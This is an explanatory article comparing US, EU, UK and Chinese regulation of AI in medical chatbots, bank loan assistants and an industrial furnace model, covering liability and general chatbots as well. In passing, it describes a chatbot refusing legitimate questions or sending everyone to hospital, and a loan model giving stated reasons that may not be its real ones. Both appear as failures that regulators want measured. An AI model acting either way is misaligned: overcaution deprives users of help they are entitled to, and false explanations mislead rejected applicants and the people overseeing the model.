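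British device rules date from 2002 and follow older EU directives. Under these rules, many symptom checkers count as Class I, so their manufacturers declare their own compliance and register the products with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In a call for evidence that drew 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls are not a random sample, but the MHRA also thinks the rules need improvement.

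A national commission published its proposals on September 10, 2026, as the government announced in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The proposals are advice to the government and have not changed the law.

### What the FDA has cleared, and what it may test

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI. However, the company UpDoc says its FDA-cleared software, which helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, uses a language model to talk to patients. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*.

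Both statements may be defensible. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model. Patients report their blood glucose by voice or text, and fixed rules calculate the insulin dose from their doctor's plan. If a language model only handles the conversation, it cannot set a dangerous dose itself, but it could still mishear "90" as "190".

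The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". UpDoc instead supplied software tests and a study of whether patients and doctors could use the product safely. The FDA found the product substantially equivalent to an older insulin system called d-Nav. Most American AI devices have used this route, known as 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In China, by contrast, 118 of the 154 AI devices approved by June 2025 had gone through a clinical trial.

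On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with ideas for regulating more open-ended products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper does not propose a change in policy, but it suggests grading each function by how independently it acts and by the consequences of a wrong answer. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk. The same symptom chatbot might do both. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer would not lower the function's grade.

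No company can run a trial for each of thousands of diseases, which is a problem for the NMPA. The FDA's answer is to examine a chatbot somewhat as medical schools examine students. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA accepts it may be unreasonable to test every conceivable input. Companies would instead test up to ten kinds of competence, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses, staying within scope and giving consistent answers to rephrased questions.

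The FDA proposes measuring errors in both directions, so excessive caution would count as a failure too. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 100 of them need emergency care. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score from a tester who counted only missed emergencies, but it would cause 9,900 needless trips. The FDA also treats refusing legitimate questions as a failure.

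The graders would have to be independent of the device company and the model's developer, even if they were language models. Under GB/T 45654, a developer may grade its own model's answers. For many products, the FDA would also want evidence from clinical use. This could mean running the chatbot on past patients' questions, or on current patients' questions without showing anyone the answers. Riskier products might need a full clinical study.

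One possible benchmark is the median clinician. A chatbot that only matched it would be worse than about half of all clinicians. It might still help patients who would otherwise see nobody, but it could leave patients worse off if they used it instead of seeing a good doctor.

Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) observes that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain how companies should derive their pass marks, and that the agency is still asking how large the samples should be. The law firm Covington adds that the paper does not settle which functions count as devices. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and key guidance followed only years later. The FDA received hundreds of comments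 on the new paper, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech* (2026).

The most controversial idea is to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, strongly supports this change, which would save its clients money. It argues that a study before launch covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Monitoring works well if someone learns that an answer was wrong, but a patient whom the chatbot wrongly sends home may go to another hospital, or die, without the company hearing about it. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

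A pilot programme called TEMPO already moves partly in this direction by exempting participating companies from authorisation before launch while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

### Updates approved in advance

The FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the original device. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect patients. The company can then make those changes without a new application. The NMPA has promised simpler requirements for some updates but has no comparable procedure.

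UpDoc's plan lets the company add newly approved insulins, translate the app into Spanish or Mandarin and connect more glucose monitors. Every automated test must pass, and readings imported from another device must match manually entered ones exactly. These strict numerical requirements apply to the fixed software around the conversation. The plan does not list replacing a language model as a permitted change.

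This matters because many suppliers use another company's model and may not control when it changes. The FDA has asked for comments on contracts and technical controls that would help suppliers detect these changes. It has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models for device companies to cite. The FDA would still assess the finished device. Chinese service registration, by contrast, requires no safety assessment report on the combined product.

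EU device companies must submit significant changes to their notified body. Under the AI Act, a system that keeps learning will not need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented at the start. In 2023, Britain's MHRA agreed with American and Canadian regulators on principles for planning changes in advance.

### The loan assistant

On April 17, 2026, three American federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses from wrong or misused models, with a reduced version. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

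The American regulators' revised guidance on model risk management excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a large American bank's conventional scoring model but not a language model that replaces it. The NFRA's rules probably work the other way round, since they automatically classify generative models in credit approval as high-risk but let banks grade conventional ones themselves.

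The guidance has little force even for the models it covers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Examiners can still act against unsafe lending under their general powers.

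Fair-lending law affects the assistant more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and it covers business loans. A lender that refuses a small business must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered.

Telling a rejected applicant why could be difficult with a language model, whose stated reasons may not be the real ones. An American bank that passes on a false explanation breaks the law even if it believes the explanation, so it has a strong reason to test whether the model's explanations are accurate. China's NFRA requires banks to record the reasoning but not to give it to rejected applicants.

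The law is less clear about unequal results that nobody intended. If the assistant recommends approving 60% of applications from women and 80% from men, the ratio is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring, and some lenders have adopted that threshold, but fair-lending law sets no number. In November 2025, the federal consumer finance regulator moved to end claims under its main lending rule that are based only on unequal results, though intentional discrimination remains illegal.

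The EU's AI Act will be more demanding, but only for loans to some borrowers. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of "natural persons", which covers a restaurant owner who borrows personally but probably not one who borrows through a company. The list also includes risk assessment and pricing for people buying life and health insurance, but not car or home insurance. The NFRA's high-risk list includes generative AI used in underwriting and claims for every type of insurance.

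Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system will assess its own compliance, without a notified body. The system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, but the Act does not define a minimum level. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A tool that only copies figures from tax returns may be exempt as a narrow procedural task, although Cooley notes that the provider must still register it in an EU database.

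These duties apply from December 2, 2027, a date also given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A supplier therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the assistant more accurate or fairer.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles took effect in May 2024. They formally apply to banks, mostly large ones, that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These banks must list their models, grade them by risk, have people who did not build a model validate it, and make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The principles also cover AI, so a large British bank would have to validate a loan assistant that falls outside the American guidance.

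The Equality Act 2010 also bans lending practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can justify them. British law therefore still covers unintended discrimination, while American federal regulators are retreating from covering it.

### The furnace model

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. A manufacturer assesses its machine's risks, prepares a technical file and declares that the machine meets the rules. Nobody else checks most machines before sale, but a notified body must check a machine if machine learning gives one of its components "self-evolving" behaviour and that component performs a safety function.

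The furnace model would probably not need this check, because it is used to save fuel and a separate shut-off protects against explosions. But frequent mistakes by the model could undermine that protection, and the manufacturer's risk assessment should account for this. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned from data but no longer changes after installation.

The AI Act would originally have applied as well, but the July 2026 amendments removed machinery from most of its high-risk provisions and required the European Commission to add suitable requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. They also narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component, so a function that only optimises performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. The furnace model optimises performance, but its failure could kill someone, so calling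 it an "optimisation tool" should not be enough to exempt it from similar requirements for machinery.

Many mills would add such a model to a furnace they already own. If the addition creates a new hazard and the mill has to alter its safety controls as a result, the mill takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer, which could include certifying the furnace.

No American agency approves AI for furnaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA can use voluntary industry standards, such as NFPA 86 for ovens and furnaces, to show that a hazard is recognised. Chinese inspectors use recommended standards in a similar way.

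OSHA also has a rule for dangerous chemical processes, which requires companies to have written procedures for assessing changes before making them. It applies to sites with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas in a process, but exempts hydrocarbons that a workplace uses only as fuel. A refinery would therefore have to formally assess the change before an AI model took over its controls, while a steel mill with a gas-fired furnace probably would not.

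A 1974 law requires British employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The main regulations on machinery (2008) and work equipment (1998) do not mention machine learning, but an employer who let an untested model control a gas furnace could still break them. Like the Chinese industrial standards, none of these rules specifies how many trial proposals a model should make, with none of them dangerous, before it takes control.

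### Who pays for a mistake

In the United States, a patient harmed by the chatbot would usually sue the company under state product liability or negligence law. Clearance through the 510(k) route generally does not protect the company from such claims, but the stricter approval for the highest-risk devices blocks many of them. The patient could also sue a doctor who relied on the chatbot. Groups of healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the products. However, developers cannot control whether a doctor reads the output.

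A new EU directive on product liability explicitly includes software and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can presume a product was defective if a defect is at least likely and the product's complexity would make it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one. Chinese courts may soon need a similar rule for models whose logic nobody can follow.

The directive covers injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. A worker burned by the furnace could claim under it, but a restaurant owner who lost business after a wrongful refusal would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. The mill could not recover the cost of its damaged furnace under the directive either, and would need a good contract with the supplier.

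It is unclear whether Britain's 1987 law on defective products covers software sold on its own. AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a court cannot hold it liable, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes. Patients may therefore have to prove that a company or clinician was negligent, which is harder than proving that a product was defective.

In the United States, state compensation schemes usually pay workers after an accident but prevent them from suing their employer. A burned worker could still sue whoever supplied the furnace's AI model, so the supplier might face a larger claim than the mill that decided to use it.

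### Content and performance

People sometimes say that China regulates the content of AI output while the West regulates its performance. China's general test partly supports this, since a medical model can fail every question on accuracy and usefulness in a minimum question bank and still score 98%.

Chinese device regulation is an exception to the summary because the NMPA examines how well a product performs, usually with evidence from a clinical trial. Its requirements for a tumour detector resemble the FDA's much more than the CAC's. They may be stricter than the FDA's in some cases, but a fair comparison would require data on similar products, and UpDoc's insulin software is very different from a program that reads CT scans.

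Banking is an even clearer counter-example, because on paper a Chinese bank has more explicit duties to test a loan assistant's performance than an American one. China's central bank recommends that a model used in lending reach an AUC of at least 0.75, while American, EU and British rules set no such figure. The NFRA requires stress tests for AI models and a risk committee's approval before a bank uses generative AI in credit decisions, while American model-risk guidance excludes generative AI. However, the central bank's standard is voluntary, and neither the central bank nor the NFRA has published results showing how well banks comply.

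Western governments also regulate content. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to a provider whose system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without adequate safeguards, even if the system was not designed to do so. Providers will need to test for this much as Chinese developers test for prohibited content. The AI Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and generated content to carry machine-readable marks, which resembles China's labelling standard.

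Chinese and Western content rules differ in what they cover and when officials check it. The Western rules above have no counterpart to "socialist core values". Chinese officials test public services before launch, whereas no Western government office puts political questions to a bank's chatbot before it can open to the public.

The summary is wrong about industrial models in both countries. A Chinese steel mill's internal model generally needs no content test, and an American mill's needs no performance test. Both mills rely mainly on older rules about gas and machinery.

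### General chatbots

The contrast between content and performance is most accurate for general chatbots, although Western regulators mostly don't measure the chatbots' performance either. Someone with chest pain can describe it to ChatGPT as easily as to a specialised symptom checker. Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". EU and British device rules also depend on the purpose the manufacturer gives the product. A company that sells a chatbot for general use can therefore avoid device regulation even if millions of people ask it about their health.

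According to MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of language model users in one study reported using a model for mental health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that commercial chatbots were among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. A patient group has called for more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for medicine.

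Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed documentation and copyright duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also test for "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, but the Act does not require developers to measure how often a chatbot misses a heart attack.

China requires some testing of public general chatbots, normally under GB/T 45654. The test requires too few accuracy questions to estimate the quality of a chatbot's medical advice, but American, EU and British regulators require no equivalent.

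A purpose-based system also gives companies a reason to stay just outside the medical category. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". In 2024, Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative feature that analyses users' readings and makes wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before launch. If the feature told a user with diabetes to change an insulin dose, the FDA's proposed grid would classify it as high-risk.
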